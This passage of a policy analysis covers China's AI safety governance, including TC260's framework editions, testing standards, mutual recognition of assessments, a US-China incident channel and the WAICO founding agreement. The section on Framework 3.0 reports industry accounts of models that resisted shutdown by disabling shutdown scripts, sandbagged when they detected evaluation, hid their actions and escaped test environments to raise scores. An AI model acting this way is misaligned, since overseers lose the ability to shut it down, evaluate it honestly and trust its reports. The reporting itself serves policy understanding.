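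Version 1.0 covers loss of human control briefly, as the last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption to the social order. TC260 describes AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The technical measures for ethical risks include little on how to prevent this, and deal mainly with discrimination, along with emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors.

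Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and added detail to the grading system. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists its five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The level depends on how intelligent the AI is, and on where and how widely people use it. A simple program that controls part of a power grid could therefore rank above a much more intelligent one in a computer game. This was a first attempt to define the levels that the Initiative had mentioned, so the fact that the Action Plan's testing clause left them out two months earlier does not mean that Chinese officials had abandoned grading.

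The 2025 edition also added a principle on preventing loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI that calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the proposed measures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage on possible "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might compete with humanity for control. The edition also discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons more fully, though one of the remedies, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0.

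Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, concluded that the main audience for version 2.0 was domestic, because the first edition had led to Chinese standards and the CAC released the second at a cybersecurity event in China, a week before UN meetings where it could have presented the document to other governments. In their view, version 2.0 did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement on AI. The official English translation and the link to the Initiative still suggest that it was at least partly a tool of diplomacy.

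### Models that cheat on tests

TC260 released the third edition of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of AI agents. The framework's preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace, beyond people's ability to predict or control it. The opening principles call for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks and name WAICO as a platform for international cooperation.

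The edition also includes a box citing industry reports of models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. According to these reports, other models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and some broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluation less reliable in new ways. This is a particular problem for the national standard because models can fairly easily recognise a fixed bank of questions as a test.

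TC260 also lists a weakness of closed models, whose developers do not publish the underlying files. The developer alone designs the safety mechanisms, and outsiders find them hard to audit. For open models, the weakness is that users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot update every copy.

Version 3.0 also repeats, almost word for word, Xi's July 2026 call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Because Version 3.0 is guidance for Chinese companies and regulators, this is further evidence that the phrase refers to monitoring within each country. But TC260 kept "promote", the verb Xi had used with foreign delegates, so it is a weaker clue to the intended audience than it seemed from his two speeches alone.

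In an interview with state television, reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared the Framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Because the Framework is guidance rather than law, a company could ignore it without breaking a rule, but might have trouble explaining itself after an accident.

### New law, agents and a safety association

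The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed an amendment on 28 October 2025 that added AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data resources and computing power, while improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This is the first time a national law has provided for monitoring and assessing AI. But the article places only a general duty on the state and does not require companies to run any tests.

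The binding rules of 2026 concern how AI treats people more than how powerful it is. Interim measures on "personified interactive services", meaning AI that imitates a human companion, came into force on 15 July. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would close their personalised agents the same day. ByteDance attributed the closure on Doubao, its chatbot, to a product adjustment. An analyst told Ma and Zhang that safety compliance and weak commercial prospects might both have played a part, so the closures are uncertain evidence of how strict the rules are. The guidelines of May 2026 and, from September, the new appendix to the Framework covered agents that carry out tasks.

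In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the authorities had also begun building a benchmark, a common set of tests, for AI model safety. The concerns included data leaks and hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. These problems arise in ordinary use, and a benchmark limited to them would not show whether a model could run a cyberattack.

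Britain and the United States assigned the testing of advanced models to government institutes. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations that Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes launched in February 2025. It has helped represent China in international discussions of AI safety, but it has no role under the filing rules and cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, predicted that WAICO would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad, while the CAC kept control of domestic regulation. If that is right, the association is unlikely to become a national testing body.

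### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Critics argue that what China calls AI safety is largely censorship. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the standards as reflecting leaders' worries about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Sheehan and Singer similarly identify control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They did not expect this to change.

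The national standard supports this criticism. It lists incitement against the state as the first risk and requires more than twice as many questions for each political risk as for defamation or the leaking of personal information. But the criticism can go too far, because most of the 31 risks are not political in a narrow sense, and regulators in many countries would recognise the concerns about discrimination, privacy and children's welfare. The tests also give companies practice in finding and fixing unwanted behaviour, which would be useful if the CAC added questions about weapons or hacking.

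CSET questions whether companies will follow the standard faithfully while rushing out new models, and criticises the standards body for becoming less transparent. A company that writes its own questions and marks its own answers has an incentive to make the test easy. The CAC can refuse a filing, which limits this, but that check probably works best on subjects officials know well, and they know far more about forbidden political speech than about virology.

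The evidence that frontier risks are gaining importance comes mostly from the Framework. Between 2024 and 2026, loss of control went from the end of a list of ethical risks to a guiding principle, with proposed controls and descriptions of real incidents. Chinese officials also tend to turn guidance into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard ten days after version 2.0. But by October 2025, the standards in effect from that plan included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which fits the older priorities. Sheehan and Singer also judged then that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the United States' system.

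Frontier risks have therefore gained much more weight in what Chinese officials recommend than in what companies must do before launching a model. Planned standards could change that. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports from early November, China is preparing safety standards that would apply from an AI system's development to its deployment, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. Officials also plan legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Standards that apply from the development stage could cover models the public has never used, which the current filing system does not cover. The reports gave no timetable.

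## Sharing information and recognising other countries' safety assessments

Under China's domestic rules, safety test results go to the company and the Chinese authorities. Under a few clauses in the international texts, information would cross borders, but it would usually be less sensitive than test results.

In the Declaration, an unnamed "we" agree to share "policies and practices" for testing, assessing, certifying and regulating AI. The Declaration names international organisations and professional institutes as partners but not foreign governments, although these governments belong to many such organisations and run some of the institutes. Point 10 of the Action Plan promotes sharing information about safety risks and threats, along with emergency response. It also calls for open platforms for best practices and for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". That phrase is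 close to the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 had published ten months earlier. That document may have been an intended candidate, but point 10 does not name it.

### Policies, methods, results and models

"Sharing" could mean very different things. A government could share a policy, so that others know what its rules require, or a test method, so that they can run the same test. It could also share a test result, which shows how a particular model performed, or access to the model, which lets outsiders run their own tests instead of relying on the first tester's results.

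| What could be shared | Example | Where the texts mention it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | A rule that chatbots must pass a test before launch | Declaration, part 3 ("policies"); Action Plan, point 10, and 2026 Chair's Statement, point 11 ("best practices") |
| A test method | Questions, software and a marking scheme | Perhaps "practices" in the Declaration; indirectly, the clauses on common standards |
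| A test result | How often a named model produced working attack code | Not directly; the Action Plan's clause on mutual recognition implies it |
| Access to a model | Foreign testers trying out a model before its release | Nowhere |

The word "information" in point 10 might cover test results. If a test found that a model could break into power stations, that would clearly be information about a threat. But a government could also comply by circulating a general warning that named no model and described no test.

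Point 5 of the Action Plan encourages developers to share technical documentation, including instructions for connecting other software to a model. It covers only "non-sensitive technology resources", so developers could easily cite sensitivity to withhold details of a dangerous capability. Chinese companies already give outsiders a good deal of access by publishing open-source models, which foreign laboratories can download and test without permission. This doesn't help with closed models, or with any model before its release.

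### How mutual recognition works for a kettle

Mutual recognition is well established in product trade. For example, a factory in Guangdong might want to sell electric kettles in New Zealand. Both countries' safety rules draw on the same international standard, which covers things like how hot the handle may get. A Chinese laboratory tests the kettle against that standard. The laboratory is accredited, meaning that a national body has examined its staff, equipment and procedures and found them competent. Once the kettle passes, it receives a certificate that the New Zealand authorities accept without repeating the tests.

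Those authorities have probably never visited the laboratory, so they need another reason to trust it. Accreditation bodies provide one by auditing each other. Under an international arrangement that China's accreditation body has joined, foreign evaluators visit each member every few years and watch it assess laboratories. If they find serious faults, the other members can suspend recognition. China therefore already accepts foreign scrutiny of its testing system for ordinary goods, though scrutiny of frontier AI would be much more sensitive.

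Countries can recognise each other's assessments while keeping their own rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, laboratories on each side can test certain products against the other's requirements. Recognising another country's standards goes further, because the importing country accepts products built to the exporting country's safety standards instead of its own.

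The Action Plan refers to recognising safety assessments, whereas point 14 of the 2026 Chair's Statement refers to "mutual recognition of standards among countries". Read literally, the later text is more demanding, although it uses only the verb "facilitate" and its stated aim is to lower the "costs and thresholds" of cooperation. China's internet regulator also seems very unlikely to accept a foreign chatbot standard that left out political content, so the statement probably refers to technical standards.

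### The missing parts for AI

In the texts, a common standard for AI is only an aim. Point 8 of the Action Plan backs dialogue between national standards bodies and supports three international ones, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can be certified against it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

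Countries also test AI models for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that tests AI models, compared Chinese and foreign benchmarks in November 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT found that the approaches were similar, but foreign tests tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A British regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a certificate showing that a chatbot's answers about Chinese history comply with Chinese policy, and a Chinese official checking for that compliance would learn little from a British certificate.

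The texts leave out most of the rest of the system. The Declaration mentions certification, but none of the texts covers the accreditation of laboratories or audits between accreditation bodies. The Action Plan provides for countries to accept each other's assessments through "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", but a platform could range from a formal scheme with binding rules to a website where countries post certificates that other countries don't have to accept.

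Other governments have not filled these gaps either. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, one co-chair listed work to do before the 2027 meeting. According to a UN transcript, the list included shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, "interoperable incident reporting" and "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". Countries still need to agree on terminology, so they are a long way from accepting each other's certificates.

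AI models are also harder to certify than products such as kettles. A developer can change a model every week, so a certificate may soon be out of date. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may behave better during the test than in normal use.

### Safety assessment as development aid

The recognition platforms appear in point 12 of the Action Plan, on capacity building, rather than point 10, on safety. Point 12 encourages "leading countries in AI" to "support developing countries" through actions such as building the platforms, setting up joint laboratories and training people.

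Given that purpose, the platforms look like a service for countries that buy AI but cannot yet test it. For example, a health ministry without a testing laboratory could rely on another country's assessment of a diagnostic tool. This would be useful, but recognition would be mostly one-way, because the ministry would have few assessments to offer in return. Recognition might also help Chinese companies sell AI abroad, since they would have one less test to pass in each market. The clause would do less for relations between China and the United States, because both can build testing laboratories without help.

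Liu, the Fudan University researcher, reads the clause similarly. His commentary places the platforms in a "chain of research cooperation, standards recognition and talent cultivation", and leaves them out of its separate discussion of security. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a July report by a Fudan team, Yao (2026) lists safety evaluation tools among the things richer countries should help poorer ones develop, alongside local computing infrastructure and models for less widely used languages. The stated goal is for developing countries to build their own capabilities and avoid new forms of dependence. A platform that only passed on Chinese or American certificates would work against that goal.

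The placement is inconclusive. Point 12 does not rule out "leading countries" both building a platform together and recognising each other's assessments. The drafters may also have grouped all the joint projects together, whatever their subject. But a negotiator who wanted China to accept foreign safety assessments of frontier models would find only weak support here, because the verb is "encourage", the platforms are one example in a list, and the list serves another purpose.

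### Warnings and emergencies

The 2026 Chair's Statement calls for emergency mechanisms "on a global scale" only against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who misuse AI, so that clause would not cover a company that lost control of its own model. The Action Plan's emergency response clause covers safety risks in general, but it doesn't specify when a government should alert others or whom it should alert.

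On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a more specific arrangement to Chinese officials in New York, a notification system for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), it would cover incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

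It accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that China and the United States would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), described China's one-page statement on the visit as "light on details".

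The two governments' descriptions differ in one respect. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House referred to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents". SI is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. However, an official could try to avoid reporting an accident by arguing that the system involved was not superintelligent.

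By 11 November the channel had no start date, and Bessent had given no details of how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). An alert would reveal an incident only after it had happened, and only if the government concerned knew about it and chose to report it.

### Tests, laboratories and standards since July 2025

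The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested how AI agents carry out routine tasks. Singapore AISI reported that this is a concern because agents with access to sensitive information can leak it. There appears to be no public record of a similar test by a Chinese government body and a foreign institute since July 2025, though technical exchanges can go unannounced.

One obstacle is the lack of an obvious Chinese partner. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in June that the China AI Safety and Development Association did not seem to be set up to test frontier models independently. Britain and China began a formal dialogue on AI that year. AI Safety in China reported that the two sides wanted to continue exchanges and "practical cooperation". A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London had said that risk testing and assessments were needed, but warned that some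 people in Britain were stretching the idea of national security too far.

Test methods have spread between countries more easily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes how Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, to study frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the findings as a sign that Chinese risk evaluations were becoming more like British and American ones in both subject and method. Inspect is open-source, so the laboratory could use it without an agreement between governments. Its use of Inspect is probably the best evidence that common methods are feasible, but it doesn't show that British officials would accept the laboratory's results.

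CAICT's tests have also moved closer to foreign practice. On 10 February 2026 it released a new version of its safety benchmark that added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to AI Safety in China. The categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. CAICT's November 2025 study of 15 open-source coding models rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, and it would have to name them before a foreign regulator could rely on the results.

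Some results reach foreign governments without any official exchange. The consultancy Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the company newsletter written by Wagner and Lindblad. The project is private, and governments have no duty to act on its findings.

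The closest official follow-up to the recognition clause came from TC260, which set up an AI safety working group on 20 March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Point 12 of the Action Plan contains the same idea, but Zhou linked it to international cooperation on safety and also called for anticipating frontier risks. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included agents, guardrails and the grading of applications, but not international recognition.

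In a November 2025 report, about 40 Chinese and foreign specialists proposed going further. A committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, published the report. According to AI Safety in China, the specialists wanted shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, and emergency protocols that could suspend risky experiments or stop a model's deployment. They also observed that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border tests of frontier models. The conference's official summaries did not mention AI safety, so the report is weak evidence of government policy.

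Governments have made more progress on agreeing to discuss standards. According to SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026), the agenda for a meeting of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Chengdu included aligning technical standards and recognising each other's standards. A separate APEC forum in the same city on 24 July produced the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (APEC, 2026), which encourages members to share experience while "bearing in mind" their diverse needs. Neither the agenda item nor the statement amounts to a scheme for accepting test results.

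The cooperation projects announced so far concern the use of AI more than its safety. In his July 2026 speech, printed by BRICS Africa Channel, Xi promised "AI application cooperation centers" with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Some of that training might cover safety testing, but he did not say so. No joint safety-testing laboratory or working platform for recognising assessments appears in the public record.

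Scientific cooperation has gone further. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, and Xu (2026) notes that China was among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated or supported them. China also co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both projects let specialists compare evidence about risks without requiring governments to disclose how their companies' models performed.

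The talks with the United States may produce the first regular exchange on testing between the two leading AI powers. In his November remarks, Bessent said the governments planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. The Declaration also uses the word "practices", and each side could share its practices by explaining how it tests without disclosing what it found. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Each government could set up such guardrails at home without sharing test results with the other.

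## The proposed international body and the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's plans with the United States for exchanging warnings and testing practices depend on an agreement between the two governments. A standing international body could make such exchanges regular among many countries, and in 2023 China supported discussing one within the UN. China later founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is outside the UN and aims mainly to help developing countries use AI. The published summaries of WAICO's founding agreement describe no power to test AI models, demand reports, or investigate or penalise members.

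### An institution to be discussed at the UN

In the last of the Initiative's eleven proposals, China supports discussing "an international institution to govern AI" within the UN framework. The promise covers only discussion, so China could keep it by joining talks that never produced an institution. The Chinese version is slightly stronger, with 积极支持 ("actively support") where the English has "support".

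The institution would coordinate work on major questions of AI development, security and governance, which could mean anything from arranging conferences to running an inspectorate. The same proposal asks for developing countries to have a bigger say in AI governance, so the drafters may have cared as much about who ran the institution as about what it did. China sent the Initiative, including this clause, to the UN panel in November 2025, four months after Li Qiang's speech proposing WAICO.

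In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create it. The Initiative's wording would allow for such an agency but doesn't require one.

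Later texts were less ambitious. The Declaration supports the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, but it refers to a governance "mechanism" instead of an institution, a term that can mean as little as a yearly meeting. In September 2024, Guterres's advisory body on AI, which included two Chinese academics, recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, but not yet an agency with powers to monitor and enforce. It thought states might need such an agency if the risks became more serious.

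Point 11 of the Action Plan supports that panel and dialogue by name. This was an easy commitment, since UN members had already agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact. A month after the Action Plan came out, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set their terms. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise existing research in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the Global Dialogue, governments and others meet once a year to compare approaches. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can examine a company's model or check whether a government is keeping its promises.

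American opposition made a stronger UN body unlikely. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China therefore risked little at the time by supporting discussion of an institution, because the discussion had almost no chance of producing one with real powers.

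### Li Qiang's proposal outside the UN

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on the same day that the Action Plan endorsed the UN's two new bodies. China Daily presented the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. In his speech, Li described global AI governance as fragmented and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

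Xi took up the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). He spoke of members cooperating on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Fudan University also reports that the Chinese government was stepping up preparations for the organization and inviting all parties to join by mid-June 2026, when it presented a white paper on global governance.

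The Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative uses the term 治理机构 ("governance institution"), whereas WAICO is a 合作组织 ("cooperation organisation"). The newer term suggests joint projects rather than rules, but names can be misleading. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China and Russia, also runs counter-terrorism exercises.

Negotiators took less than a year to go from the proposal for WAICO to a signed agreement. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and governments did not adopt its statute until October 1956. Rival powers disagreed over nuclear inspection, while the states that signed WAICO's agreement had much less to argue about if they were only founding a forum for cooperation. Most of them also had no advanced AI industry to protect.

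### What the founding agreement provides

The account below relies on summaries of the agreement, not the treaty text. The main ones come from China's Foreign Ministry, Chinese state television and SESEC. They describe the organisation's purposes and structure but contain little about voting or funding.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance, and guides AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective, along with safe and ethical AI. Safety is thus one of WAICO's purposes, but having that purpose does not by itself give the organisation authority over its members.

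WAICO members are to follow the UN Charter and put people at the centre of AI development. They also commit to respecting national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

**Functions.** The clearest account of the planned work comes from China Central Television's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which gives three priorities:

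- Capacity building comes first, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
- WAICO would also match supply with demand. For example, an agriculture ministry that wanted software to recognise crop diseases could find a company or laboratory able to provide it. Members would work together on industry and open-source AI as well.
- The third priority is support for the UN, including work on the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

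None of the three is about safety, although safety is among the purposes. Joint research could include testing methods, and policy exchanges could cover domestic testing rules, but only if the members chose to do this. The Chinese emphasis on results that are 接地气, or down to earth, suggests that training courses and working software will take priority over frontier risks.

Any state can join WAICO, and the Council, its decision-making body, can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Observers in international organisations usually attend meetings and speak but do not vote, so this status could let the United States follow WAICO's work without endorsing it. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies, even though they build almost all the most capable models and would have to cooperate in any serious testing of them.

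The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could create a group on model testing without amending the agreement. That group could write testing methods and test models that developers volunteered, but it could not make a developer hand over a model without a further legal commitment from members.

China Central Television reported that the agreement covers decision-making procedures, but the summaries do not describe them. This is one of the most important gaps, because if the Council has to decide by consensus, any member can block action against itself or a friend, which it couldn't do alone under majority voting. In February 2006, the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three opponents could have prevented this.

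The summaries don't explain how members divide the annual contributions, so it is unclear how much WAICO would depend on Chinese funding. A large Chinese share would make it easier for poorer countries to join and give China more influence over staffing and projects.

Article 15 sets a low threshold of three ratifications for the agreement to enter into force. The IAEA needed eighteen, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so it could not start work without some of the main nuclear powers. WAICO could start with three countries that have no frontier AI companies, although China's early ratification rules this out.

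The summaries leave out the terms for withdrawal. These terms hardly matter for an organisation that mainly offers training and contacts, because a member that leaves loses those benefits and escapes only its contribution. They would matter far more if WAICO checked compliance. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 but still had to accept inspections under a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

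### Its powers beside those of the IAEA

| Power | IAEA | WAICO, according to the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Inspectors measure nuclear material and take samples, which laboratories analyse | No power to test AI models |
| Reports | States under its inspection system must keep records and declare their nuclear material | No duty to report on models or tests; members exchange policies and good practices |
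| Access to sites | Inspectors visit nuclear sites and can seek special inspections elsewhere | None |
| Investigation | The agency compares declarations with its own findings and asks the state to explain differences | None |
| Response to a breach | The board can report a state to the Security Council and cut off the agency's help; members can also suspend a persistent offender's rights | None |
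| Help with technology | Training, equipment and advice, for example on radiotherapy for cancer | The first priority |

The IAEA's dealings with North Korea in 1992 and 1993 show how the agency's powers work together. North Korea declared how much plutonium it had produced, but analysis of samples taken by inspectors did not match the declaration. The agency then asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the board reported it to the Security Council. At each stage, the agency relied on a duty that North Korea had already accepted. For WAICO to do the same, its members would first have to make a promise about AI that outsiders could check, then agree to supply information and admit visitors.

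The IAEA's example also shows that an organisation's powers can come partly from outside its founding treaty. Countries accept the agency's inspectors through a separate agreement, not simply by joining. For most countries, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires this agreement. Another treaty could in principle give WAICO a similar role, but no such treaty exists for AI.

Chinese state media has presented WAICO's lack of powers as an attraction. China Central Television called the organisation a platform for exchange and cooperation that would bring no "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on countries' AI development, and reassured potential members that they could still cooperate with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for constraints that members consider necessary, but a government that planned to send inspectors would be unlikely to recruit members this way.

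The way Russia joined WAICO is some independent evidence that the organisation has limited power over its members. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty that gives an international organisation some of the state's powers or makes the organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The Russian government instead accepted WAICO's agreement by its own decree in November 2026, so its lawyers presumably concluded that the agreement did neither. The agreement could still impose minor duties, such as paying contributions, but a Council power to order inspections would be hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

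### Who has joined, and whether the agreement is in force

SESEC lists 37 members, grouped below by region, with the eight that signed at the end of July 2026 in italics:

- **Asia (16):** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, *Brunei*, *Iran* and *Vietnam*.
- **Africa (13):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia, *Sudan*, *Tanzania* and *Togo*.
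- **Latin America and the Caribbean (5):** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and *Dominica*.
- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Serbia and *Georgia*.

The seniority of the signatories varied. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, while Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office. Among the later group, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that ministers from Brunei and Togo attended a ceremony where Vietnam was represented by its acting head of mission in Beijing. These differences may reflect travel plans more than the governments' enthusiasm.

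Yicai's report on the Foreign Ministry's November remarks does not identify the 38th founding member. Chinese officials use "founding member" for countries that have signed, whether or not they have agreed to be bound.

SESEC notes that a science exchange centre linked to the Chinese government estimated that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is generous, since national figures add up to about two-fifths of the world's people, with more than two-fifths of those in China. The list includes no member of the European Union or of the G7 group of rich democracies. India is also missing, although it belongs to BRICS alongside several WAICO members, including Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa.

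China's ratification came on 6 November, at the end of a legislative session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that lawmakers at the same meeting adopted new laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the ratification showed China's commitment to "筹建" (preparing and setting up) the organisation. He also promised to help turn it into a working body, so the ministry did not yet regard WAICO as fully established.

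Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) added that the Russian Foreign Ministry would notify China's government, which suggests China keeps the official record of which states have joined.

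Russia accepted the agreement rather than ratifying it, but acceptance has the same effect under the general law of treaties. So although China's is the only ratification on public record, the agreement appears to need only one more state to enter into force. This assumes that Article 15 counts acceptances, as such clauses usually do, and that Russia has sent its notification.

No public report up to early December shows a third state joining in this way, but one of the 35 or so other signatories will probably do so soon. China's most recent comparable project moved quickly. In May 2025, 33 states signed a treaty in Hong Kong to create an international mediation organisation, which opened that October. WAICO could still begin with far fewer than 38 full members if most signatories have not ratified by then.

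### Arguments over WAICO's purpose

The Chinese government presents WAICO mainly as a development body. Xi called it a major step to answer the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) in the Daily News, Botswana's government newspaper. In November, Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

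The case for such a body is strong. Many of its members have few AI specialists and little computing power, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does much international work on AI policy, does not represent them well. These members may reasonably care more about getting useful AI than about the risks of frontier models they do not make.

China would be by far the largest supplier of technology within the organisation, so a matching service between companies with AI to sell and governments that need it could work partly as a sales channel for Chinese products. A poor country might still gain a great deal from a cheap Chinese medical model that it could run on its own computers. But it would also want independent advice on whether the model was safe, and WAICO's stated priorities do not include providing such advice.

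A more critical view is that WAICO helps China build a group of friendly states and spread its own rules. SESEC calls WAICO the product of years of Chinese effort to shape an alternative governance system rather than accept existing rules. It also sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether the organisation will be genuinely pluralist or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

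Standards could spread this way without a vote. If WAICO trained officials from a dozen countries to test chatbots, using teaching materials from Chinese experts, those officials might later start from the methods they knew when writing their own rules, including the question banks and pass marks of China's national standard. Xi's 2025 remarks about cooperation on governance rules and technical standards make this more plausible. Countries could still leave out the political questions, and some might replace them with their own.

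The claim that WAICO is a closed bloc is weaker, because any state can join and members can work with whomever they like. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked group that SESEC describes as WAICO's counterpart. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the European Union, and membership would require them to apply its AI Act. For countries like these, joining WAICO looks more like a way to keep several options open than a decision to side with China. The absence of rich democracies still matters because they are the states most likely to challenge Chinese proposals.

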